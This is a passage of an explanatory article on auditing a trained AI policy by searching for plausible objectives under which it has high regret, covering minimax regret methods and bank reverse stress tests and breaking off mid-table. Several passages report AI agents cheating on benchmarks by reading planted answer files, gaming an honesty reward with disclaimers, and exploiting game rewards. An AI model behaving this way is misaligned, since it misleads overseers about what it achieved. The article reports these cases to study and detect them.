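# Searching for plausible objectives under which a trained policy fails

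## What it means to search for an objective under which a policy fails

A trained policy is an AI system seen as a rule that maps situations to actions. Developers usually judge it by the reward it earned in training or by its score on a fixed set of tests. An auditor can also leave the policy unchanged and search for an objective, meaning a standard for scoring behaviour, that someone could reasonably hold given the evidence and under which the policy scores poorly. If the auditor finds one, the people responsible for the system can argue about whether they care about that objective.

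In most safety testing, by contrast, testers choose a standard and then look for situations in which the system breaks it. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of this kind for AI agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out whole tasks. In one task, the agent has to use visual clues to work out where a photograph was taken, and the researchers leave a file with the coordinates where the agent can find it. An agent that notices the file has not cheated unless it reads it. The standard of honest work stays the same across ten kinds of task, from chess to protein design, and only the situations change. Phan and colleagues warn that a low score does not prove an agent honest, since an agent that passes up the planted opportunities might still take others.

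The two searches yield different evidence. Anyone can replay a failing situation and watch the agent open the file. Finding an objective under which the policy fails reveals no new behaviour, so what remains to be argued is whether to take that objective seriously.

### Definitions

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. At each step, the policy $\pi$ takes an action $a$ in situation $s$ with probability $\pi(a \mid s)$. An objective is a reward function $r(s,a)$, which gives a number for taking action $a$ in situation $s$. The proxy reward, $\tilde r$, is the objective that the developers used in training as a substitute for what people want, which nobody has written down in full.

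Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, explain why an objective is hard to specify exactly. People find it very hard to turn their preferences into exact numbers, and they would have to do so for every combination of situation and action. They also tend to confuse the value of a situation itself with the value of the situations it leads to.

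Occupancy records how often a policy visits each situation and action, with later steps discounted. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, write it as

$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{1}\{s_t = s,\ a_t = a\}\Big],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ is at least 0 and below 1, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals one when the policy is in $s$ and takes $a$ at step $t$, and zero otherwise. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the first step carries a weight of 0.1, the next 0.09, the one after that 0.081, and the weights add up to one. The value of a policy on an objective is then reward times occupancy, summed over everything the policy does:

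$$V(\pi, r) = \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,\mu_\pi(s,a).$$

Writing value this way separates occupancy, which depends on the policy and its environment, from the objective, which depends on what people want. An auditor can therefore measure occupancy once and score the same behaviour on as many objectives as she likes, without running the system again.

A low value is not yet a failure, because some objectives are hard for any policy to satisfy. Regret corrects for this. It is the value of the best available policy for an objective, minus the value of the policy under audit:

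$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi, r) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi', r) - V(\pi, r).$$

As Regan and Boutilier point out, a policy is penalized under a reward function only if some other policy would have scored higher under that same function. The best available policy differs between objectives, so making this comparison requires solving a new planning problem for each one.

Regret can also guide a search over situations. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) describes a training method called PAIRED, in which one program designs game levels and two others play them. The designer earns reward for the gap between the two players' scores, which serves as an estimate of regret. An audit of objectives would instead keep the levels fixed and vary the scoring rule, which PAIRED leaves unchanged.

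The remaining terms describe that search. The plausible set, $\mathcal{R}$, contains the objectives that the auditor is willing to take seriously, given the evidence. Regan and Boutilier get theirs from limits that an expert lays down, from a user's answers to questions, or from watching how people behave. The failure threshold, $\tau$, is the level of regret that counts as failure, and the auditor has to fix it beforehand. The trained policy then fails if

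$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi, r) > \tau \quad \text{for some } r \in \mathcal{R},$$

and the objective that the search returns as proof is the witness objective. Regan and Boutilier keep the word "witness" for the reward with the largest regret in the set. Other kinds of search pick their witnesses by other rules.

### Why the search needs limits

Without a plausible set the verdict is worthless. Take any trained policy $\pi$ and any alternative $\pi'$ with a different occupancy, choose a positive number $c$, and build the objective

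$$r = c\,(\mu_{\pi'} - \mu_\pi).$$

This rewards whatever the alternative does more often and penalises whatever the trained policy does more often. On this objective the alternative wins by

$$V(\pi', r) - V(\pi, r) = c \sum_{s,a} \big(\mu_{\pi'}(s,a) - \mu_\pi(s,a)\big)^2,$$

which is a sum of squares and therefore positive. Raising $c$ pushes the regret past any threshold. The only policy that escapes is one with no real alternative. A flawless courier fails under an objective that pays for collisions. The trick works in reverse as well, since an objective that gives zero to everything leaves every policy with zero regret. An auditor with no limits could convict or acquit at will.

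The constant $c$ also matters in practice, because doubling every reward doubles the regret without changing anyone's preferences. A regret threshold of 0.1 is therefore meaningful only after the auditor has fixed the scale of the objectives.

Limits that cover only some situations can leave the same problem. Liu and colleagues train policies against the worst reward in a set, which contains only rewards with a given correlation to the proxy reward and a given mean and variance. They measure these over the situations and actions visited by a reference policy, a known, accepted policy used for comparison. The conditions don't constrain rewards where the reference policy never goes, so the worst-case reward there can be arbitrarily low. An auditor who used this set unchanged would fail any trained policy that did something new, even if it was a clear improvement. For the same reason, the lower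 bound that Liu and colleagues prove on a policy's gain over the reference policy applies only to policies that stay within the situations and actions the reference policy visits.

The set can also be too small. If it contains only the proxy reward, the audit just measures the training score again. The objectives worth finding differ from the proxy reward but fit everything the auditor knows about what the designers wanted. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) gives the standard example. An engineer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward for those terrains and checks it only in places without lava, because she doesn't think of it. A reward with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour in every place she checked. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore treat the written reward as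 an observation about what Alice wanted in a particular setting, and they regard two rewards that lead to similar behaviour in that setting as equally likely. By that reasoning, the reward with the lava penalty belongs in the plausible set even though Alice never wrote it.

The penalty exposes the failure only when the auditor computes occupancy in a world that contains lava. In a world without lava, every policy has zero occupancy on lava, so the penalty adds no regret, however large it is. Someone who searches over objectives therefore also has to choose the situations in which to measure behaviour, and a poor choice can leave a failure undetected under every objective in the set.

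### Illustration: a courier policy

A small invented example makes the definitions concrete. A company has trained a courier policy, F, which scores 0.9 on speed and 0.4 on safety, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The only other available policy, G, is slower and safer: it scores 0.6 on speed and 0.8 on safety. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write a reward as a weighted sum of features, and the courier's objective has the same form, with weight $w$ on speed and $1-w$ on safety. If the two scores are averages over everything the policy does, discounted in the usual way, then the value of each policy is the weighted sum of its scores:

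$$V(F, w) = 0.9w + 0.4(1-w) = 0.4 + 0.5w$$

$$V(G, w) = 0.6w + 0.8(1-w) = 0.8 - 0.2w$$

The more an objective favours speed, the better F does and the worse G does. They tie where $0.4 + 0.5w = 0.8 - 0.2w$, which gives $w = 4/7$, or about 0.571. Below that weight G is the better policy, and the regret of F is the gap between them, $(0.8 - 0.2w) - (0.4 + 0.5w) = 0.4 - 0.7w$. Above it F is itself the best available policy and has no regret. In one line,

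$$\mathrm{Reg}(F, w) = \max(0,\ 0.4 - 0.7w).$$

With equal weights, for instance, F is worth 0.65 and G 0.70, so F has a regret of 0.05.

The auditor considers any $w$ from 0.3 to 0.9 plausible, perhaps because customers in a hurry and residents along the route would weigh speed differently. Regret above 0.1 counts as failure. Since the weights add up to one and both scores run from 0 to 1, nobody can inflate the regret by rescaling the objective. Whether F passes depends on how the auditor uses the range of $w$, which varies between schools of auditors.

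### Reasons to doubt the training objective

The search is useful because proxy rewards do not always match what people want. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a recent example. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. Staff later traced the habit to the training for an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, the reward for that playful style scored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without them. The Nerdy setting produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin".

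The habit spread beyond the Nerdy setting, even though the developers had applied the reward only there. As creature words became more common in that setting, they rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy personality. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward from training, but GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, and it had the habit too.

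The goblins were a success under the reward as written, but a small failure under the nearest sensible alternative, a playful style without verbal tics. According to OpenAI, no sharp drop in a test score pointed to the failure. Users and employees found the alternative objective by reading answers and growing tired of them. An auditor would try to find it before release, which is much harder than recognising it afterwards.

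Goblins do little damage, but the same mechanism is more worrying when the reward is for honesty. Phan and colleagues report that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, rolled back a training run after agents learned, among other things, to game an honesty reward with excessive disclaimers. A reader who wanted candour and a usable answer would score those disclaimers very differently from the honesty reward.

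Researchers are not usually being careless when they train a policy on an objective other than the one they care about. Dharna and colleagues, who collected 26 cases of surprising behaviour in AI systems, show this with NetHack, a dungeon game in which the player must fetch an amulet from the bottom and carry it back to the surface. Success is so rare that a system learns nothing if only success is rewarded, so researchers commonly train on the game score, even though they know it isn't the real objective. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters.

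The auditor in the courier example only changes the weights on things the reward already measures, and a later NetHack agent shows a failure that this method would miss. The agent's task was to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down, and it succeeded 40% of the time without leaving the first level. It ate a yellow mould that causes hallucinations, which make every monster on the screen change shape at random, and waited until one of them looked like the Oracle. The reward function did not distinguish that monster from the real Oracle. An objective that exposes this failure has to include whether the character is hallucinating, which the reward left out. Similarly, the courier's auditor can discover that safety deserves more weight but not that the couriers are rude, because the reward doesn't measure rudeness.

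Dharna and colleagues separate flawed rewards from flawed environments, in which the reward is reasonable but the system exploits a bug. They concede that the boundary is fuzzy, and the hallucinating agent is close to it. The distinction still matters for repairs, which usually involve changing a flawed reward or fixing the bug in a flawed environment.

Developers have made progress on cheating, one well-known symptom of this mismatch. In September 2026, Phan and colleagues compared nine agents and found that Claude Opus 5.5 cheated least, at 11.2% overall, and Grok 4.7 most, at 77.9%, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 47%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December the newer GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of scenarios on the safety firm Gray Swan's own test, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%. The tests differ, so the drop for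 Astra is only a rough indication. But Gemini 3.8 Flash did badly on both (75% in September), which makes it less likely that Gray Swan's test was easier to pass. Developers can apparently do a lot about a failure once somebody has named the standard, and the purpose of a search over objectives is to find standards that nobody has named yet.

### Rival ways to search

People who already run similar searches disagree about what to look for. Researchers in robust optimisation set bounds on the objective and judge a policy by the worst objective within them. In a reverse stress test, bank supervisors have banks start from a stated failure and work back to a plausible scenario that would cause it. In scenario discovery, public-policy analysts run a plan through many simulated futures and use simple rules to describe those in which it fails. Bayesian decision theorists assign probabilities to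 the objectives and calculate the expected regret, so an objective under which the policy does terribly counts for little if it is improbable. Many engineers who test AI systems prefer to keep the objective fixed and search for situations in which the system fails, because others can reproduce what they find.

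## Finding the worst objective within fixed bounds

A worst-case search is appealing because it bounds the trained policy's regret even when the auditor doesn't know which objective people really hold, provided that objective is in the plausible set. If the largest regret in the set is 0.05, the trained policy falls at most 0.05 short of the best available policy under the true objective. If customers and residents hold different objectives and both are in the set, the bound covers both groups. Unlike a Bayesian, the auditor doesn't have to assign a probability to each objective.

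Regan and Boutilier worked this out for reward-uncertain Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model that lists the situations, the actions, the probability that each action leads from one situation to another, and a reward function. In the reward-uncertain version, a set of possible reward functions replaces the single one. Their definition has three stages. The first is the regret of a policy on a single objective, $\mathrm{Reg}(\pi, r)$, and the other two build on it:

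$$\mathrm{MR}(\pi, \mathcal{R}) = \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \mathrm{Reg}(\pi, r)$$

$$\mathrm{MMR}(\mathcal{R}) = \min_{\pi} \mathrm{MR}(\pi, \mathcal{R})$$

Maximum regret is the policy's largest regret in the plausible set, and it occurs at the witness. Minimax regret is the lowest maximum regret that any policy can achieve. Regan and Boutilier describe it as a game in which a decision maker chooses a policy and an adversary then chooses the reward that maximizes that policy's regret. The statistician Leonard Savage suggested the criterion in 1954, without endorsing it.

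An auditor needs only the maximum regret, because the policy is already fixed. Minimax regret is for design, when someone is still choosing a policy. An auditor may still want to know it, because if it is above the failure threshold, no policy could have passed. In that case, the people responsible should reconsider the threshold or how broad the set of objectives is before they blame the policy.

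### Maximin and minimax regret

Most work on robust optimisation for these models uses a different criterion, maximin, which picks the policy with the highest worst-case value:

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} V(\pi, r).$$

The two criteria disagree about the courier policies F and G, where the plausible weight on speed runs from 0.3 to 0.9.

| Policy | Lowest value | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|
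| F (fast) | 0.55, at $w = 0.3$ | 0.19, at $w = 0.3$ |
| G (safe) | 0.62, at $w = 0.9$ | 0.23, at $w = 0.9$ |

If only these two policies are available, maximin picks G and minimax regret picks F. Maximin compares F's lowest score with G's lowest score, which occur on different objectives, and ignores how the other policy scores on each. When speed has a weight of 0.9, for example, G scores 0.62 and F scores 0.85. An objective on which every policy scores badly can decide a maximin comparison, even if the choice of policy hardly matters there. Minimax regret avoids this problem because it measures how far each policy falls short of the best available score on the same objective.

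F fails the audit because its maximum regret of 0.19 is above the threshold of 0.1, but G fails too. If the company can also randomise, sending F on about 55% of runs and G on the rest, the maximum regret falls to 0.104, the same at both ends of the range. No other mixture does better, and this one is still just above the threshold. The auditor's verdict on F is therefore correct, but the company would be wrong to infer from it that a courier that passes the audit is available.

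### How the search finds the witness

An auditor can find the witness by hand when the objective has a single weight, but real objectives have more parts. Regan and Boutilier assume that the plausible rewards form a bounded polytope, a region with flat sides defined by linear inequalities $C r \le d$. These inequalities might restrict one reward to between 0 and 5, or require one reward to be no larger than another.

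A policy's value is linear in the reward, and the best attainable value is the maximum of these linear functions. Regret is therefore convex in the reward, and its maximum lies at a corner of the polytope. The courier's range has two corners, 0.3 and 0.9. But if 50 rewards each vary between their own bounds, there are $2^{50}$ corners, more than a thousand trillion, which is too many to check.

Regan and Boutilier turn the search into a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. Slightly simplified, it is

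$$\max_{r,\,v,\,I}\ (1-\gamma)\sum_s \alpha(s)\,v(s) \;-\; \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,\mu_\pi(s,a)$$

subject to

$$v(s) \le r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s') + M\,\big(1 - I(s,a)\big) \quad \text{for all } s, a,$$

$$\sum_a I(s,a) = 1, \qquad I(s,a) \in \{0,1\}, \qquad C r \le d.$$

The first sum in the objective is the value of a rival policy, which the solver chooses together with the reward. The second is the value of the audited policy, whose occupancy $\mu_\pi$ the auditor has already measured. Here $\alpha(s)$ is the probability of starting in situation $s$, $P$ gives the transition probabilities, and $v(s)$ is the discounted reward that the rival collects from $s$ onwards. Each $I(s,a)$ is one if the rival takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and zero otherwise. The constant $M$ is large enough that the first constraint limits $v(s)$ only for the action the rival takes, where it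 keeps $v(s)$ from exceeding what that action earns. The optimal value is the maximum regret, and the $r$ that achieves it is the witness.

The exact method is hard to solve because it needs a switch for every pair of situation and action. In Regan and Boutilier's tests, the computing time grew faster than the number of situations, and they found the method feasible only for small problems. Their faster version, the linear relaxation, lets the switches take fractional values. If two actions are each half switched on, both constraints gain a slack of $M/2$, and $v(s)$ can rise above the value any real policy could achieve. Regan and Boutilier therefore discard $v$, keep the reward, and solve an ordinary planning problem to get the true regret for that reward.

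That figure is a lower bound on the maximum regret, because the reward that produces it is in the plausible set but another reward might produce more. A search on the courier that stopped at $w = 0.5$ would find a regret of 0.05, well below the threshold, and miss the regret of 0.19 at the end of the range. An auditor can therefore use the relaxation to fail a policy but not to clear one. The relaxed program's own optimum is an upper bound, because loosening constraints can only raise a maximum, but the stray multiples of $M$ can make it too high to be useful. On random problems, the resulting error in minimax regret averaged well under 10%, which is encouraging about the method in general but doesn't guarantee a small error for the particular policy under audit.

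Regan and Boutilier also tried alternating between finding the best rival for a fixed reward and finding the worst reward for a fixed rival, but this can get stuck. If the auditor starts at $w = 0.6$, the best rival to F is F itself, so the regret is zero under every reward and the search stops.

The design step uses constraint generation, which runs the witness search repeatedly and keeps a list of the witnesses found. A master problem picks the policy with the lowest maximum regret on the listed objectives, and the mixed-integer program then searches for an unlisted objective on which that policy has higher regret. For the courier, suppose the procedure starts with F and an empty list. The search returns $w = 0.3$, with a regret of 0.19. G has no regret on that objective, so the master problem switches to G, and the search returns $w = 0.9$, with a regret of 0.23. With both objectives listed,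 F has the lower maximum regret, at 0.19. The search finds nothing worse, and the procedure ends. The master problem is an easy linear program. Finding witnesses takes nearly all the computation, and an auditor who skips the design step still has to find them.

### One objective for the whole run

The same $r$ appears in every constraint of the program, so the adversary must use one reward function for the whole run. Solving the problem one time step at a time would be quicker, and it works for maximin. Regan and Boutilier argue that for regret it would give the adversary too much power by allowing a different reward at each stage. Such an adversary could weigh safety heavily on the streets where the courier hurries and speed heavily on the streets where it slows down. The regret would then accumulate throughout the day under an objective that no customer or resident holds.

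Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020) study the size of this error in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, using a finite list of candidate models that can differ in their costs and in where actions lead. If an adversary may switch between models at every step, the computed regret is at least as large as the true maximum regret, and the possible excess grows with the length of the run and how far the models differ. As a compromise, they let the adversary switch only every $n$ steps. A larger $n$ gives better policies but takes longer to compute.

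An auditor can still use an overestimate to pass a policy, because a policy that stays below the threshold against the step-by-step adversary also stays below it on every objective in the set. Exceeding the threshold against that adversary doesn't prove that the policy fails, since there may be no single objective in the set on which it does.

### Asking people about the witness

When a policy fails under a plausible objective, someone can object that nobody actually wants that objective. Regan and Boutilier's program lets a user rule out such objectives by answering yes-or-no questions of the form "is the reward for this action in this situation at least $b$?", where $b$ is the midpoint of the current bounds, so that either answer halves the range. Since people find such numbers hard to judge, the question can also be posed as a choice between a sure outcome and a gamble.

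This is efficient because of how the program chooses its questions. For each reward, it multiplies the width of the remaining range by how often the current policy, or the witness's rival policy, collects that reward. It then asks about the reward with the largest product. Asking about a reward that neither policy ever collects would be useless, because that reward cannot affect the regret.

In the courier example, it is enough to ask one question, whether the weight on speed is at least 0.6, the midpoint of the range. If it is, F is the better policy on every remaining objective, so F passes. If it is lower, G's maximum regret falls to 0.02, so G passes.

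Regan and Boutilier tested the method on 20 random problems, each with ten situations, five actions and therefore 50 unknown rewards. It reached zero regret after fewer than 100 questions on average. It found near-optimal policies in fewer than 50, though proving them near-optimal took longer. At the end, the unknown rewards still had 67.8% of their original total range. Always asking about the reward with the widest range, a simpler rule, cut this to 15.6% but reduced regret more slowly. People can evidently leave most of an objective vague with little effect on which policy is best.

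In the second, more realistic test, a controller had to share three units of computing resource between two servers as demand changed. The problem had 90 situations, ten actions and 900 rewards. With the linear relaxation, each minimax computation took less than three seconds. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered only 12% of the rewards, compared with 68% when the maximin policy guided the questions.

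These are small problems with a complete list of situations. The simulated user also answered every question correctly, whereas a real one may be unsure or inconsistent. Regan and Boutilier list noisy answers as future work.

### Faster searches and their limits

The adversary's rival policy must be the best policy for some plausible reward, since otherwise the adversary could do better by switching to one that is. Regan and Boutilier (2010), in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, call such policies nondominated and use them to avoid the mixed-integer program. Given a list of them, an auditor takes each rival $\pi'$ in turn and solves a small linear program for the reward that gives it the largest lead:

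$$\mathrm{MR}(\pi, \mathcal{R}) = \max_{\pi' \in \Gamma}\ \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\ \big[V(\pi', r) - V(\pi, r)\big],$$

where $\Gamma$ is the set of nondominated policies. In the courier example the only rival to F is G, whose lead is $0.4 - 0.7w$, and the answer of 0.19 follows at once. On very small random problems, this took roughly a tenth of the time of the mixed-integer version.

Somebody still has to compile the list, which can be enormous. Its length depends mainly on the reward dimension, meaning how many separate numbers it takes to specify the reward, and much less on the number of situations. With a two-dimensional reward, going from four situations to 64 raised the average number of nondominated policies only from about 3.5 to 11. More dimensions, with the situations held at 64, had a far larger effect:

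| Reward dimension | Nondominated policies (average) | Time to list them (average) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 second |
| 4 | 10 | 5 seconds |
| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

An auditor can manage the search for the worst objective even in a fairly large world if the objective depends on a few broad considerations, such as speed and safety, but not if every situation has its own unknown reward.

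A partial list of rivals is quicker but, like the relaxation, gives only a lower bound on the maximum regret. A year later, Regan and Boutilier's *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs* introduced an algorithm that also gives an upper bound. It builds the list gradually and at each stage computes $\varepsilon$, the most by which the best policy on the list can fall short of the true optimum under any plausible reward. The maximum regret is at most the lower bound plus $\varepsilon$. If that sum is below the threshold, the policy passes, which the relaxation cannot show.

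One test of the method used a model of a system that prompts people with dementia through everyday tasks such as washing their hands. The objective had 12 unknown numbers, which described how a caregiver would weigh finishing the task against delay and intrusive prompts. The program started with less than 5% of the nondominated policies and revised its list during the ten seconds allowed for each answer. The bound on regret fell to 20% of its starting level after about 12 questions, and the program reached the optimal policy after about 60. When the list stayed fixed, the bound stopped falling at around 18%.

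Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, gave a faster way to list the nondominated policies. Each of these policies is optimal in one region of the space of rewards. The algorithm moves from each region to its neighbours to find their policies, so its running time grows only in proportion to the number of nondominated policies. On problems with 64 states and a four-dimensional reward, an approximate version took 26 seconds to get within 5% of the true minimax regret, compared with 243 seconds for the 2010 method. The number of regions remains the obstacle, since in the worst case every deterministic policy has its own region.

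No algorithm is likely to remove the difficulty altogether, because finding the minimax-regret policy is NP-hard, as Huan Xu and Shie Mannor proved in 2009. The running time of every known exact method can grow explosively with the size of the problem. Restricting the search to deterministic policies can make the problem harder. Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke (2024) study a worst-case model that limits how many situations may depart from their expected rewards and transitions. Earlier work had found the best randomised policy efficiently when only rewards are uncertain, but finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard even if only one final reward may deviate.

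An auditor can avoid much of this difficulty by replacing the polytope with a finite list of objectives. Auditing a fixed policy against 100 candidates means solving 100 ordinary planning problems, but the guarantee covers only the candidates on the list. For the design step, *Regret based Robust Solutions for Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Ahmed, Varakantham and colleagues, 2013) uses samples of this kind to handle uncertain transitions as well as rewards.

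### Small sets of policies

When a policy fails, one can look for a better compromise or prepare several policies and choose between them once the true model is known. Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026) consider the second approach in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*. The courier company needs only two policies. If it learns before each delivery how much the people concerned care about speed, it can choose F when the weight on speed is above 4/7 and G when it is below, with zero regret throughout the range.

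Lutz and colleagues assume a finite list of candidate models, which may differ in their rewards, transitions or both. They prove that the problem is NP-hard even when the set of policies contains only one. In their proof, each candidate model represents one clause of a logical formula, and a policy with zero regret on every model exists only if some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause. Their algorithm, KAPS, searches over ways to group the models and choose a policy for each group, and discards any branch that provably cannot beat the best solution found so far.

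In all six kinds of test problem, adding a second policy produced the biggest drop in regret. In a power-management problem and in Frozen Lake, a game of crossing ice with hidden holes, the second policy reduced regret to zero. With one policy and a five-minute limit, KAPS proved its answer optimal on nine of 13 problems, compared with three for an earlier exact method. On a maintenance problem with two policies, it finished within about 100 seconds even with 501 situations or 100 candidate models.

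This suggests that the witness in some audit failures may represent a group of users whom a second policy would serve well. But adding a second policy works only if someone can tell in time which objective applies, and it doesn't help when one policy must serve people who disagree, such as the customers and residents who share a street with the courier.

### The charge of excessive pessimism

Xu and Mannor raised the common objection that planning for the worst case may lead to an overly conservative policy. They proposed computing the whole range of trade-offs between expected-case and worst-case performance and letting the decision maker choose.

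Defenders of minimax regret answer that the complaint is about maximin, since an objective on which no policy can do well adds no regret. The 2009 experiments support them. The minimax-regret policies beat the maximin policies by a wide margin on the simulated user's actual objective. After the first few questions, they even had better worst-case values, because their questions had been more informative. Liu and colleagues, whose own training method uses worst-case value, suggest minimax regret as a promising next step when the correlation with the proxy reward is itself uncertain.

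*Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) gives an example in which worst-case scoring produces a tie. A system scores each response by the lowest value that any candidate reward assigns it. Two responses both score zero, so the rule cannot pick out the good one. Comparing maximum regret can break such a tie, but not always. If one candidate reward gives 1 to the first response and 0 to the second, and another does the reverse, both responses have a maximum regret of 1. The only way to break that tie is to learn more about which reward is right.

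The witness is also extreme by construction, because it lies at a corner of the set and can push many rewards to their limits at once. Even if each limit is reasonable on its own, the combination may not match anyone's actual objective. Two remedies are to ask people about the witness and to use the budget that Wu and colleagues study, which allows only a few departures at a time. Both shrink the set, so the objection that the witness is too pessimistic becomes a dispute about how to justify the bounds. If the bounds are sound, a defender can fairly say that the witness is extreme only among objectives the auditor had already agreed to take seriously.

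A more basic objection to using regret is that a policy can fall short of the best possible one without harming anyone. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make this point in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*. They propose comparing a system with what would happen if nobody deployed it, and they count its performance as detrimental only if it falls below that baseline. At $w = 0.3$ the courier F scores 0.55, when G would have scored 0.74. If having no courier would score 0.2, F fails the audit but is still a large improvement over no courier. If having no courier would score 0.7, F is detrimental, although its regret is the same. An auditor who reports a witness can tell which case applies by scoring the no-deployment case on the same objective.

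## How bank supervisors work back from failure to a scenario

An auditor must define the limits of the plausible set before starting a worst-case search. In a reverse stress test, bank supervisors instead specify a failure, such as a large loss of capital, and each bank works back to a scenario that would cause it. The plausibility of one scenario is easier to discuss than the limits of a whole set.

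An ordinary stress test starts with a scenario, such as a deep recession, and uses a model to calculate the loan losses, the lost income and finally the bank's remaining capital. A reverse stress test starts with the bank's failure and works back to a scenario that would cause it. In both tests the bank and its plan stay fixed while the scenario varies, so the scenario plays the same role as the objective in an audit of a trained policy.

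### Why supervisors fix the failure first

Banks that choose their own scenarios tend to choose ones they survive. In *Why banks failed the stress test*, Andrew Haldane (2009), executive director for financial stability at the Bank of England, recalls a seminar held a few years before the 2008 financial crisis. Officials asked banks which stresses they routinely tested, and the banks described very modest ones. One banker explained that staff had "absolutely no incentive" to show management anything severe. If such a shock came, they would lose their bonuses and possibly their jobs, and the authorities would have to rescue the bank anyway, as governments did when the crisis came.

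Even a bank with better incentives could have picked too mild a scenario, because people forget distant disasters. British banks had to simulate the kind of stress that comes once in 25 years. Haldane notes that, as of 2007, the worst economic growth of the previous 25 years was −1.4%, but the average one-in-25-year result in records going back to 1857 was −3.8%.

Starting from the failure deals with both problems. A bank can't stop at a recession it survives, because the test requires a scenario in which it fails. Haldane supported reverse tests as a way for banks to find weak areas in their balance sheets, alongside common scenarios written by the authorities.

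Supervisors also argue that a bank knows its own weak points better than an outsider. A single scenario for a whole banking sector has to focus on shocks that hurt most banks, so it may miss the one that would cause a lender with an unusual loan book to fail. The Basel Committee's *Stress testing* (2026), guidance from the international body of bank supervisors, recommends that banks tailor scenarios to their own businesses and use reverse tests to find their core vulnerabilities.

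### How the rules define failure

Britain adopted the method early. The Financial Services Authority, which regulated British banks at the time, published its rule in December 2009, and banks had to be ready to run the test a year later. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which later took over the job, still requires firms to test their business plans to failure.

The PRA's *Reverse stress testing* (2015) defines failure as the point at which the market loses confidence in a firm and the firm can no longer do business. Trading partners might refuse to deal with it, or shareholders might refuse to put in new capital. This can happen well before the firm runs out of money, so a bank that searched only for ways to exhaust its capital would miss some of the ways it could fail.

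*Reverse stress-testing surgeries* (2011), a set of FSA answers to firms' questions, explains how to search for a scenario in which a firm fails. The firm can start from a cause (the market notices that it has lent too much to a risky sector), a consequence (other firms refuse to deal with it) or an impact (its revenue dries up), and then work out the rest of the scenario. It should begin with many scenarios, discard those it would survive by using the countermeasures it already has, and select the most likely of the rest. A ranking is enough, so it doesn't need to estimate probabilities.

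The FSA also let firms consider scenarios in which they took so little risk that competitors drove them out of business. The slow courier G can also fail through too much caution, since it fails the audit when people care a lot about speed.

Other European supervisors adopted the method slowly. The European Banking Authority (EBA) reviewed national supervisors in 2013 and found that only a few required reverse stress tests, often just as part of planning for a bank's recovery, according to its *Final report on guidelines on institutions’ stress testing*. It also found that the scenarios banks used in their general stress tests were still not severe enough. The EBA included reverse stress testing among the subjects that needed attention when it revised its guidelines.

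### Adjusting the severity until the bank fails

The Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *Geopolitical tensions highlighted as risk to financial stability* (2024) summarises an exercise in which banks had to find severe but plausible scenarios that would push their capital below the legal minimum. *Exploring vulnerabilities through reverse stress testing* (Adams-Kane, 2024) describes the procedure. The supervisor sets the capital outcome, and each bank writes a scenario that fits its own business and runs it through its model. The bank then adjusts the scenario's severity and reruns the model until the resulting capital roughly matches the target.

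In simplified form, the bank looks for a number $k$ such that

$$L(x_0 + k\,d) \approx L^*,$$

where $x_0$ is the expected path of the economy, $d$ is the pattern of shocks in the bank's story, $k$ is their severity, $L$ is the loss that the model predicts and $L^*$ is the target loss. If the story is a housing crash, $d$ might combine falling house prices with rising unemployment, and a larger $k$ makes both worse.

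The 13 banks' scenarios varied widely, with unemployment ranging from 8% to 18% and the fall in economic output from 3% to 24%, according to *Banks asses what stressors could destroy capital buffers* (2024), a report in Good Returns, a trade publication for financial advisers. New Zealand's unemployment rate had reached 11.2% in 1991, so at least one bank would breach its minimum in a downturn with lower unemployment than the country had already experienced.

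Some of this spread is expected, because the target was the legal minimum and banks with more spare capital had further to fall. The banks' scenarios also differed, and included recessions, an earthquake, a volcanic eruption in Auckland and an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand's deputy governor reports in *Financial stability at a glance* that six of the 13 made geopolitical risk a key element. Several banks concluded that a combination of events was the most likely cause of a breach. Adams-Kane names unemployment and property prices as the most important drivers of the large loan losses.

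### The nearest failing objective for the courier

The same loop works on the fast courier, F, if the auditor varies the weight on speed, $w$. Suppose her best guess is $w = 0.6$. F has no regret there, so she lowers the weight and recalculates:

| Weight on speed | Regret of F | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0 | lower the weight |
| 0.50 | 0.05 | lower it further |
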